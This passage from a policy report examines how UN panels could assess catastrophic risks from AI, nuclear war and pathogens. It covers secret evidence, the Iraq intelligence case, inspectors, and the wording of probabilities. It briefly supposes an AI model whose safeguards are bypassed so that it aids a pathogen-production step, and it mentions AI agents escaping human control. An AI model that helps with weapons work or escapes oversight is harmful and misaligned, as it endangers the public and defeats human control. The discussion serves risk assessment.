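It would be best to start with common methods, because they would improve every later comparison without requiring anyone to reveal secrets. The UN could begin with a few scenarios and ask governments to volunteer. Its disaster risk office could manage the common template, since it has already worked with the International Science Council on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes. The specialist panels could then choose the largest disagreements for joint study. Collecting reports without a common method would be worthwhile only as a first step, mainly to find out what exists.

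The AI panel could use some of this work immediately, because its mandate lets it review existing research, including the tests that AI institutes publish. It could not use the parts of national assessments that deal with military AI. National reports on engineered pathogens would be harder to use, because no UN panel assesses that risk and someone would have to receive and question the reports.

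### What states without assessors would gain

Most governments cannot test an advanced AI model or calculate how nuclear war would affect the climate, but they could use scenarios produced by others. A small island state that imports most of its food could take a credible estimate of how long harvests might fail elsewhere after a nuclear war and compare it with the food in its warehouses. A health ministry could take a pandemic scenario in which half the population falls ill and work out how many nurses could still work.

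They should not copy the scores, however. The UK's impact scores reflect British hospitals, power lines and emergency services, and the same outbreak could be far worse in a country with few doctors. The global part of an assessment, such as how fast a virus spreads, would transfer much better than the national part. A shared template that separated the two would let a government reuse the global part and fill in the national part itself.

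States without assessors could also ask better questions. If a company offered a government an AI system for its hospitals, officials could ask whether anyone had tested the model's safeguards in the languages their patients speak. The network's tests in ten languages show why officials should not rely on results in English.

Countries without large research institutes would gain more if they helped to choose the scenarios. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that, for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and he calls for fair access to computing power and data. A template written only by countries with large research institutes would probably neglect those concerns. It might cover in detail a model's escape from a laboratory in California but leave out what would happen if a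 foreign company suddenly switched off a system that a poorer country's hospitals depended on.

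## How can a public report be accurate when key evidence is secret?

A public report can be accurate without publishing its evidence, but only if someone independent has examined that evidence and the report includes the doubts about it. In October 2002 the US government published a short version of a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons that left out many of the assessment's doubts. International inspectors, who could enter Iraqi sites, contradicted several of the published version's main claims before the war began the following March. The UN's scientific panels have no such access, so they would need other methods. The right method depends on why the evidence is secret.

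### Three reasons for secrecy

Governments keep state secrets to protect their plans, weapons and spying methods. Companies keep secrets because the information would help competitors, embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits. An information hazard is information that would help an attacker no matter who released it.

Publishing the first two kinds of secret mainly hurts the owner. Assessors can therefore bargain with the owner, wait until the secret has lost its value, or ask lawmakers to compel disclosure to someone who will keep it confidential. These options don't make an information hazard safe to publish. Even if a laboratory were happy to publish its method for making a virus more dangerous, assessors should leave it out of a public report.

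A single document can contain state secrets, company secrets and information hazards. Suppose an AI company reports on whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, using a defence ministry's advice about what attackers have tried. The ministry's advice is a state secret, the design of the model's safeguards is a company secret, and the model's best answers are an information hazard. Assessors should judge each item separately, because the company may be tempted to use a good reason for withholding one item to withhold the others. For example, it might want to hide an embarrassing safety score, even though such a score rarely reveals how to carry out an attack.

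### Working from public evidence

The easiest remedy is to reconstruct the secret evidence from published research, satellite images, trade records and similar sources. The UN's 1988 group did its work without any country's nuclear target list.

Public evidence is sometimes better than what intelligence agencies collect. The Intelligence Science Board, which advised the head of the CIA, thought that all the valuable information on genetic engineering was probably in the public literature, which left the agencies badly placed to warn about it. Its report, *The State of Science and Technology Analysis in the Intelligence Community* (2004), was secret until the CIA released it in 2018. *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, says outside researchers are ahead of the agencies on China's production of microchips and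 Russia's evasion of sanctions. Advanced AI is harder to assess from public evidence because companies keep much of the best evidence private.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for four years. In the meantime, the agency's analysts studied satellite images but could not conclude whether Iraq was obeying the Security Council's nuclear restrictions. When the inspectors went back, they visited buildings that the images showed were new or rebuilt, and found no sign of nuclear work in them. The images could not show what was happening inside, so an analyst who expected the worst could have counted every one of those buildings as evidence of nuclear work.

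### Scientists with security clearances

A government can also let outside scientists study its secret data and publish what it agrees to release. The United States did this with MEDEA, a programme that gave environmental scientists access to data from spy satellites and the Navy. *The MEDEA Program*, by Baker and Zall, describes how it worked. Both took part, Zall as a CIA officer, so their account is favourable, but much of the data they discuss is now public.

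The programme resulted from a 1990 request by Al Gore, then a senator. Two years later the CIA set up a task force of about 70 scientists and gave each a high-level clearance. The scientists found that many of the intelligence agencies' pictures were of little scientific use, because satellites built to monitor military sites had rarely photographed oceans, forests or ice. The agencies agreed to take about 1,800 new images of places that interested the scientists.

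The government released the images in two ways. In 1995 President Clinton declassified more than 800,000 pictures from the earliest spy satellites, whose technology was by then decades old. For newer images, engineers reduced the detail to one-metre resolution and made sure nobody could restore the original sharpness. These images were still sharp enough to follow a melting ice floe through the summer.

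Researchers using declassified sonar data from submarines, together with satellite measurements, found that the ice across more than a third of the Arctic Ocean thinned from an average of 3.64 metres in 1980 to 1.89 metres in 2008. MEDEA also helped the United States and Russia publish joint atlases of the Arctic Ocean. Russian databases then held 85 per cent of all observations of the ocean, and the atlases more than doubled the data available to American scientists.

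MEDEA worked because the government wanted to hide the quality of its cameras, not the state of the ice. Once the engineers had blurred the pictures, little in them was sensitive. The same approach could work for studying the smoke from large fires or the spread of fallout. It would be much less useful for a weapons programme or an unreleased AI model, where what the scientists want to study is the secret.

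MEDEA also depended on the government of the day. It ended in 2001, resumed in 2008 and closed again in 2015. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the CIA confirmed the second closure days after President Obama had called climate change an immediate risk to national security. The CIA said that the projects were complete. Thousands of Arctic satellite pictures were waiting when the scientists returned in 2008, but only because nobody had cancelled the order for them in 2001. An international assessor probably could not count on evidence being collected by chance during such a gap.

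### Confidential reports to an international body

States have accepted a more permanent arrangement for nuclear material and chemicals. They report confidentially to an international body, its inspectors check the reports, and it publishes its general conclusions.

Under a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count and weigh the material and put seals and cameras in place to detect any removal. The agency must protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns. Every year it publishes a short statement of its conclusions, which lists the countries where it found no sign that anyone had diverted material. It also gives its member governments a longer, unpublished report. Readers of the public statement can learn whether the agency is satisfied with a country without learning the layout of that country's enrichment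 plant.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to protect company secrets too, because it inspects commercial chemical plants. Under an annex to its treaty, sensitive documents carry one of three levels of protection, staff see only what their work requires, and a special commission can settle disputes between states over leaks. The treaty also allows "managed access" in challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one state can demand in another. The host may cover equipment and switch off computers, but must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding anything banned. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real dispute.

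These rules would work better for AI companies than today's arrangement, where METR could read the messages of OpenAI's agents only because the company let it. A company could hand over its full test results under similar protection, and the international body could publish whether the results supported the company's public claims. Member governments that distrust one another could read a longer version of the findings, which would discourage the staff from favouring anyone.

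Inspectors who start from a declaration can miss what it leaves out. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering the country's secret weapons programme. Governments responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though each country decides whether to accept it. No treaty yet requires an AI company or a government to declare anything about its models.

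### A public report with a secret annex

US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, which covers other countries' weapons, terrorism, hacking and new technologies. The law requires an unclassified report to Congress but allows a secret annex to protect sources and methods. The public text gives the agencies' judgements, usually without the intercepted messages, images and informants' reports behind them. Intelligence chiefs also answer lawmakers' questions, partly in public and partly in private. The UK similarly has a secret risk assessment and a public register.

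The main advantage is that some people outside the agencies can compare the public judgements with the secret material. A senator who thinks the public version is misleading can object, though they may not be able to explain why publicly. Readers can't make the comparison themselves, so they must rely on the senators to do it.

A government may also choose what to release for political reasons. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the agencies to publish more of their analysis to inform the public and to support "U.S. strategic narratives". These aims are compatible only when the evidence favours the government's policy.

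A public report can still be frank about what is missing. In its *Overview of the Report*, the US presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) said it could not discuss many of its findings on Iran, North Korea, China and Russia. But it did tell readers that US intelligence agencies had only limited access to critical information about several of their most important targets. A UN report could likewise disclose how much is known while keeping the details secret.

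A secret UN annex would also raise the problem of who could read it. Governments would be unlikely to put valuable information in it if all 193 member states had access, but if only a few did, the rest would have to trust the states that had read it.

### Two versions of the Iraq estimate

In September 2002, as the United States debated attacking Iraq, senators asked the intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment. The agencies completed the secret estimate on 1 October and published a White Paper on the same subject three days later. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) notes that the White Paper came out a week before lawmakers were to vote on the use of force.

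The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the White Paper with the classified estimate line by line. White House officials had asked for the White Paper in May, before anyone had requested the estimate. Once the estimate was under way, officials decided to reuse its key judgements in the White Paper. Their edits for publication made the agencies sound much surer than they were.

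The table compares both versions with what the inspectors reported before the war and what investigators concluded afterwards.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public White Paper | Inspectors before the war | Conclusion after the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department disagreed | Most specialists thought so and some did not, with no agency named | Probably for rockets, and no sign of a revived nuclear programme | Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 |
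| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, based on "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" | A few empty warheads, and old mustard gas shells already known to the UN | Iraq had destroyed its stockpile after the 1991 war |
| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some | Iraq has some, and could potentially use them against the US homeland | No mobile or underground factories found | No active programme, and the UN had destroyed the last factory in 1996 |
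| Drones | Probably for spreading biological agents, but Air Force intelligence disagreed | Most analysts thought so, with no mention of the Air Force's view | Unresolved | Not for biological weapons |
| Missiles | Some could fly further than the UN allowed | The same | Confirmed, and destruction under way | Confirmed |

The official in charge of the White Paper told Senate staff that he had removed "we" for style, because he did not know whether the paper would name the agencies as its authors. This is plausible, since he had given the same advice in May. But it did not justify removing the expressions of doubt as well. A 1998 White Paper almost never used "we" but still included phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". His explanation also doesn't account for the missing admission about chemical weapons or the added words about the US homeland.

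Officials had a better reason not to name the agencies that disagreed. If Iraq learned that a US agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know that rockets were a convincing cover story. But by early 2003 Iraq was already giving inspectors that explanation, so the secrecy was not useful for long.

Readers lost a lot because the dissenters were the specialists. The Energy Department had the agencies' nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence was responsible for technical analysis of drones. Even the word "most" was misleading. Of the four agencies that analysed every kind of evidence about the tubes, two thought the tubes were for a nuclear programme and two thought they probably were not. The majority depended on counting two more agencies, whose main job was to collect intelligence.

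In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados treats the early drafts of the White Paper as evidence of a campaign to win public support for an invasion. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The two findings are compatible because a government can decide what to publish and when without pressuring its analysts.

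The public estimate of Iraq's weapons would have been wrong even if it had included every caveat. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about those weapons. The agencies had assumed, not unreasonably, that Saddam Hussein was still hiding weapons as he had in the past. They then supported this assumption with nearly worthless secret reports and did not make clear how weak the reports were. Officials left out further doubts when they prepared the estimate for the public.

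Most of the doubts left out of the public report did not need to be secret. Including the words "we judge" would not have exposed an informant or a satellite. Admitting ignorance sometimes helps an enemy, and officials left out a section on when Iraq might use its weapons partly because it would have shown Saddam what they thought he was thinking. But such omissions should be exceptions that editors have to justify.

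A simple safeguard is for someone outside the drafting team to check, before publication, that each judgement is equally confident in the secret and public versions. Senate staff made that comparison for the US intelligence estimate on Iraq, but their committee published it 21 months after the public version appeared. The National Security Archive (2004) lists three successive releases of the estimate. The second, which contained its key findings, came in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

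### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 under a new Security Council resolution and left on 18 March 2003, the day before the war began. The IAEA covered nuclear weapons, and UNMOVIC, a UN inspection commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, and the IAEA made 237 inspections at 148 sites, 27 of them new.

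The two bodies reported to the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA, had sent specialists in uranium centrifuges to investigate the tubes. They studied designs, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed Iraqi staff. The Americans had found the tubes' precise specifications suspicious. The inspectors traced changes in those specifications to years of failed attempts to copy a foreign rocket. They concluded that the tubes probably had nothing to do with centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

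The IAEA also examined documents, supplied by several governments, that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and found they were forged. ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

Blix was more guarded. Inspectors had checked trucks for mobile laboratories and used ground-penetrating radar to look for buried factories, but had found neither. Iraq still could not account for large quantities of the chemical and biological weapons it had once made. Blix thought it would take months to settle the main questions, even if Iraq cooperated.

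In his last briefing, reported in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), Blix warned against concluding that something exists merely because it is unaccounted for, but he also did not claim that Iraq had nothing left. His conclusion was right given the evidence, and much closer to the truth than the estimate. The inspectors did agree with the Americans that one type of missile broke the UN's limits on range, and they supervised the destruction of 72 of them.

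After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for weapons of mass destruction. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war (Kerr 2004, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*). RFE/RL reported that he did not believe any weapons were still hidden, but could not entirely rule it out.

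Before the war, an international body with its own access had therefore publicly corrected one of the world's best-funded intelligence services on the most important points. It could do this because its staff, unlike the analysts, could visit the places in question. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) still warned that inspectors had not had time to complete their assessment, and that forged documents about one deal did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium.

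The inspectors still needed information from governments. American and French aircraft took pictures for them, and Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. The IAEA repeatedly asked states for leads and received more towards the end, but they remained limited.

### Why a scientific panel could not do the same

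The inspectors had powers that no UN scientific panel has. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to give them immediate access to any site they chose, and they visited presidential compounds and private homes without warning. UNMOVIC's staff found that access was almost always prompt.

Legal powers were not enough by themselves. UNSCOM, the commission that inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998, also had sweeping rights but met far more obstruction. Blix thought Iraq's better cooperation with UNMOVIC might well be due to strong outside pressure, and by then American and British forces were gathering near Iraq's borders. Even so, UNMOVIC struggled to get frank testimony. It requested private interviews with 54 Iraqis and was able to hold 14.

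The panels on AI and nuclear war can ask for evidence and publish any refusals. The Security Council could in theory order a state to cooperate, unless a permanent member vetoed the order, but nobody will threaten to invade a country for refusing to show the AI panel a model's test results. A list of refusals is much weaker than an inspection, but readers could use it to see which conclusions rest on what the owner of a technology chose to reveal.

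UNSCOM's history also shows the danger of working too closely with national intelligence agencies. It borrowed many of its experts from governments and relied heavily on their intelligence, which helped it uncover weapons Iraq had hidden. But in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. UNSCOM's chairman denied that it had spied for anyone, but the reports supported Iraq's long-standing accusations of spying, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. At the end of 1999 the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that they get nothing in return.

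This history makes it risky to copy MEDEA at the UN. Members of the AI panel have promised not to take instructions from any government, but a scientist with a security clearance needs a government's permission to publish anything based on its secrets. Colleagues from rival states would reasonably wonder what a cleared member was withholding. It would be safer for governments to run such programmes at home and release data for the panel to use, as the United States and Russia released their Arctic atlases.

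### How to report a dangerous finding

Information hazards need different treatment. By 2011, two research teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked them to publish their conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. But many scientists wanted those details to watch for similar changes in wild viruses, and nobody had a practical way to share them only with people who had a good reason to see them. The board reversed its advice in 2012 after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in full. Anyone planning to leave details out of a report should therefore also decide who may still see them.

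Suppose, for example, that a national AI institute tests whether a commercial AI model helps biology graduates complete one difficult step in producing a dangerous virus. For safety, the researchers use a harmless virus that they expect to behave in much the same way. Of the 20 graduates who use the model, 14 succeed, compared with 5 of the 20 who work without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred such trials.

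The full report would name the step, the dangerous virus and the questions that got past the model's safeguards, and it would quote the most useful answers. A public version might read:

> In a controlled test, a commercial AI model helped biology graduates with one difficult laboratory step also relevant to biological weapons. Of the 20 graduates who used the model, 14 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 20 who did not. The test used a harmless virus and covered only one of several steps, so it does not show that the graduates could have made a weapon. We do not name the step or the dangerous virus, and we have withheld the questions. Eight reviewers from five countries read the full report. Seven agreed with this summary, and one thought it overstated the effect.

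The numbers, the limits of the test and the reviewer's dissent can stay because they help readers judge the result and give an attacker almost no useful information. A headline such as "AI helps people make biological weapons" would protect the same secrets but remove all the doubt, which is the mistake the White Paper's editors made.

Attackers can learn from the public version that AI might be worth trying, but this adds little risk because researchers already discuss the possibility openly. Naming the model would be riskier while its safeguards were weak. The institute could warn the company privately and publish the name once the company had fixed the problem. If anyone can download the model, a fix would not reach copies already downloaded, so the institute would have to weigh how much naming the model would help attackers against the public's interest in knowing which product is dangerous.

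Readers could not repeat the experiment, check whether the harmless virus was a fair substitute, or find out whether the model's advice was already in a textbook. The institute could at least publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. If the institute released the report years later, readers could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. Until then, they would have to take the reviewers' word on whether this step actually stops attackers, and the importance of the finding depends on that.

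## How should uncertain risks be worded for the public?

A UN report should print a number beside every word for likelihood, because readers often misunderstand words such as "likely". For example, a panel might write that a serious accident with an engineered virus is "very unlikely" in the next decade, meaning a chance of about 2 per cent. One reader may take this as zero and another as 30 per cent. If the experts can't defend any number, they should say so in the report and explain what the risk depends on.

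### The same word on two official scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives IPCC scientists seven phrases, each tied to a fixed range of probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets a similar scale for US intelligence analysts. The last column of the table shows how Americans understood four of the phrases in a survey reported in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015).

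| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence | American survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain, or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% | — |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 40–75% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% | — |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 0–15% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, or almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% | — |

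US analysts call an 85 per cent chance "very likely", but IPCC authors call it only "likely". For a 60 per cent chance, their terms are "likely" and "about as likely as not" respectively. Someone who read a US assessment and a UN report on the same danger could therefore think they disagreed even if their estimates were identical.

The IPCC's ranges also overlap, since anything "very likely" is "likely" too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted the scale to remove the overlap, so that "likely" means 66 to 90 per cent and "very likely" means 90 to 95 per cent.

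Neither scale works well for rare catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", includes both a one-in-a-million chance and a 0.9 per cent chance. If nuclear war had a 0.9 per cent chance of starting in any given year, it would be "exceptionally unlikely" this year but have about a 24 per cent chance of happening within thirty years. For risks like this, authors should give figures, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 each year".

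The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood. Authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, then use both to choose one of five levels of confidence. For example, a fair coin has only a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but anyone can state that chance with very high confidence. Because likelihood and confidence are different, IPCC authors are not allowed to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

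Even specialists find this system hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors used it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Authors may also leave out the confidence level when it is high, and few lay readers would guess that this is what the omission means. US analysts have a simpler rule against putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

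### What readers think the words mean

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, and a second could also open the IPCC's table translating the phrases into probabilities. A third group saw the official range printed beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

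When the text gave no numbers, a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. The median answer was 33 per cent for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so the typical reader did not distinguish between them. With numbers, the medians fell to 24 and 17 per cent, and the share of answers outside the official ranges fell from 53 to 41 per cent. Double negatives probably caused some of the confusion, since three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained "not".

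A much larger experiment had similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Respondents read eight IPCC sentences, either with access to the table or with the range beside each phrase. In every sample, they thought the probabilities were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, according to Fordham University, where the psychologist David Budescu works.

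Printing the numerical range in the same sentence as the phrase roughly doubled the share of answers that fell within it, from about 19 to 37 per cent for "very likely" and from 16 to 32 per cent for "very unlikely". Most answers still fell outside the range. Political beliefs may be part of the reason, because some people are reluctant to accept strong claims about climate change. Views on AI could have a similar effect.

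*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the US intelligence scale on 924 people, about half of them in Australia. Each person gave a lowest and highest plausible value for every phrase, and the researchers measured how much this range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 per cent and the official range is 5 to 20 per cent, the overlap is 10 points out of a total span of 19, or 53 per cent.

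The average overlap was 32 per cent with words alone, 39 per cent with a link to the table, and 66 per cent with the numbers in brackets. Fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it. Readers in the brackets group could copy the range they saw, so the experiment does not show that they understood probability any better. But they did get the intended message, which is what a public report needs to convey.

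Specialists also disagree about these words. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less. Avalanches are rare on any given slope, so even a modest chance may have seemed high to them. A virologist and an AI engineer could easily mean different probabilities by "likely" too.

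One alternative is to redefine the words to match what readers already take them to mean. When Ho, Budescu and colleagues did this, the share of British readers' answers that fell within the defined ranges rose from 27 to 50 per cent. But the readers had not changed their answers, and most of the new ranges were wider. "Likely" would begin at 40 per cent, so it could describe something that probably won't happen. Printing the numbers is a better solution.

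Many people will read a UN report through an AI summary, which can introduce further errors. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to give probabilities for 11 phrases that express likelihood. The models ranked the phrases much as people do but gave somewhat higher figures. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 per cent for people. People are also split over the word, with some taking it to mean almost no chance and others a nearly even one. UN authors should avoid using it to say how likely something is.

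### Translation into six languages

The UN publishes its main documents in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, and translations can go badly wrong. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, found that the Chinese edition of the IPCC's 2007 report translated "unlikely" with a word that means "impossible". When they showed the word to 84 Chinese students, 51 per cent gave it a probability of zero.

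Correct translations did not solve the problem. The median Chinese reader took "likely" to mean 50 per cent and "very likely" to mean 70 per cent, both among students and among people in a public park. Chinese readers' answers were generally closer to 50 per cent than British readers' answers, although the park visitors' answers were further from it for two of the low-probability phrases.

*Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022) studied 50 speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin and found no clear one-to-one match between probability phrases across languages. For eight of the phrases, the three Mandarin translators each chose different words. The final French and German translations of "likely" were *possible* and *möglich*, which normally mean "possible".

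Better translators would help, but some differences come from culture. *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, a study of American and German-speaking accountants, gave some of the German speakers the terms in English. It attributed some differences to translation, but found that differences due to language and culture were more widespread. Numbers avoid much of this problem, because 70 per cent means the same in every language. In Budescu's large experiment, printing the numerical ranges also brought the interpretations of readers of different languages closer together.

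### When nobody can defend a probability

For many destructive technologies, there is too little evidence to choose a phrase from either scale. A UN panel could then follow Mastrandrea and colleagues, who advise authors to be only as precise as the evidence allows. If authors know the direction of an effect but not its size, they should give the direction. If they know only the order of magnitude, they should give that. If they understand the process too poorly even for this, they should describe the evidence, the level of agreement and the factors that matter most.

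The first option is to publish a range from an expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. The organisers define the event precisely and choose experts with different views. Each expert privately gives a probability and the reasons for it, then may revise the figure after a discussion. They answer privately at first because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The 2022 forecasts of nuclear catastrophe in RAND's review are an example of such expert judgements.

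A single average of experts' estimates can hide the disagreement a government most needs to know about. If nine experts put a risk at 1 per cent and one puts it at 50 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 5.9 per cent, a figure none of them believes. The panel should publish all ten answers and explain why one expert is so worried. It could also ask the experts about related events in the next year, such as whether another AI company will disclose a breach by its own agents. Their record on those questions would give readers some idea of how far to trust their longer-term forecasts.

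The panel could instead describe what would happen under stated conditions, as the US National Academies did in 2025 for four hypothetical nuclear wars of different sizes. This works well when scientists understand the consequences of an event better than its causes. The panel should rate its certainty about the causes and the consequences separately, because readers can easily mistake a confident description of a war's effects for a prediction that the war will happen.

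Another approach is to explain who disagrees and why, which is much more informative than saying only that experts are divided. The dispute over nuclear winter, for example, is mainly about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. A government that knows this can fund research on fires and soot. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* notes that an IPCC report may describe the competing interpretations when its authors can't reach consensus.

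Finally, the panel can say that no reliable estimate exists. The UN's AI panel did so in September 2026 when it discussed whether more capable agents could escape human control. This was honest, but a panel that says this should also explain what is already known and what research could produce an estimate. Otherwise, some readers will take the statement to mean that the danger is small, and others that experts are hiding something terrible.

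For loss of control over AI, the report should probably combine these methods. It could say that no reliable estimate exists, describe two or three specific scenarios, and print the full range of expert opinion in an annex. For the climate effects of nuclear war, the scenario should come first because scientists understand the physics much better.

### Do numbers invent precision?

Critics of vague wording argue that it lets authors warn of a danger without committing themselves. If a panel writes that AI "could" cause a catastrophe, no later event can prove it wrong. Ho, Budescu and colleagues suggest that people may avoid numbers partly because numbers expose errors in judgement, but that is a good reason for the public to want them. Unexplained wording also has a bad record. The National Intelligence University counts the secret 2002 estimate on Iraq among the intelligence estimates that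 used confidence language without explaining it.

The opposite worry is that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls the US scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and says that analysts have wasted time debating whether something was likely or very likely. Between 2004 and 2011, the director of a Canadian intelligence unit added figures such as "1/10" to its reports, and members of the unit resisted at first. According to his account, summarised by Wintle and colleagues, they got used to the figures, which made them pay more attention to their judgements.

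Giving a risk as a range removes much of the worry about false precision. In the Illinois experiment, volunteers who saw narrower ranges for "very likely" also gave narrower ranges themselves, 11 points wide on average compared with 23. A range as wide as "between 1 and 30 per cent" is unsatisfying, but if readers notice the width, a panel can use it to show serious doubt.

The case against vague words is stronger when an assessment's authors have even a rough number in mind. If they have none, clearly explaining why they can't give one is better than making one up.

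Numbers can mislead if the event is vague. Two readers may agree that "loss of control" has a 5 per cent chance while one imagines a breach lasting a few days and the other imagines human extinction. People also react more strongly to a 10 per cent chance of dying than to a 90 per cent chance of surviving, although both describe the same risk. Reports should define the event and, where it helps, give both the chance that it happens and the chance that it doesn't.

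### One finding in plain words

The UN's 1988 study of nuclear war included an estimate that can serve as an example. In technical language, it would read roughly: "Following a major exchange in northern summer, mean surface temperatures over mid-latitude continents decline by 5–20°C within two weeks." A public version could say:

> Suppose that a major nuclear war in June or July set many large cities on fire. Smoke would block much of the sunlight over the northern half of the world. Within two weeks, land in a belt that includes much of the United States, Europe and China would likely (66–90% chance) be 5 to 20°C colder than normal on average. Many harvests would fail. We have medium confidence in this finding. Climate models consistently predict severe cooling from this much smoke, but we do not know how much smoke modern cities would produce. We would expect less cooling if new research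 showed that rain quickly removes most of the soot, and more if surveys found that cities contain more fuel than we assumed. This finding does not cover how likely such a war is.

The 1988 group gave no probability or confidence rating, so the ones here only illustrate what a modern panel might write. They are in separate sentences, as the US directive requires. The third paragraph follows the directive's rule that analysts should, where appropriate, identify what would change their judgement. This would also help journalists, who could check a new study of city fires against that paragraph.

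The panel should test a passage like this on ordinary readers in all six languages before publishing it. The test doesn't have to be large or expensive, since 84 students were enough to expose the IPCC's mistake in Chinese.

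## Would governments trust the assessments and act on them?

Many governments would probably trust a UN assessment, but trust alone seldom makes them act. The ozone assessments changed policy more than most because they informed a treaty whose members had already agreed to review their rules regularly. The UN's AI panel is not tied to such a treaty. Its members were appointed despite opposition from the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. There seems to be no public example of a government changing a law or a budget because of the panel's reports.

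### Credible, relevant and legitimate

Researchers who study scientific advice usually ask whether its users find it credible, relevant and legitimate. Users find an assessment credible if they believe the science, relevant if it helps with a decision they face, and legitimate if they think the process was fair to them. In *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Pearce and Mahony use much the same test to discuss the IPCC.

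Governments may not trust or act on an assessment even if its science is good. Pearce and Mahony report that few Indian scientists and officials took part in the IPCC's work, partly because many Indians suspected it might be a tool of Western diplomacy. They could have suspected this without disputing any of the temperature records.

Improving an assessment in one respect can make it worse in another. For example, a report that governments help to write may seem more legitimate but less credible.

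### How ozone findings led to tighter rules

CFCs are chemicals that were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the main CFCs by half before the end of the century.

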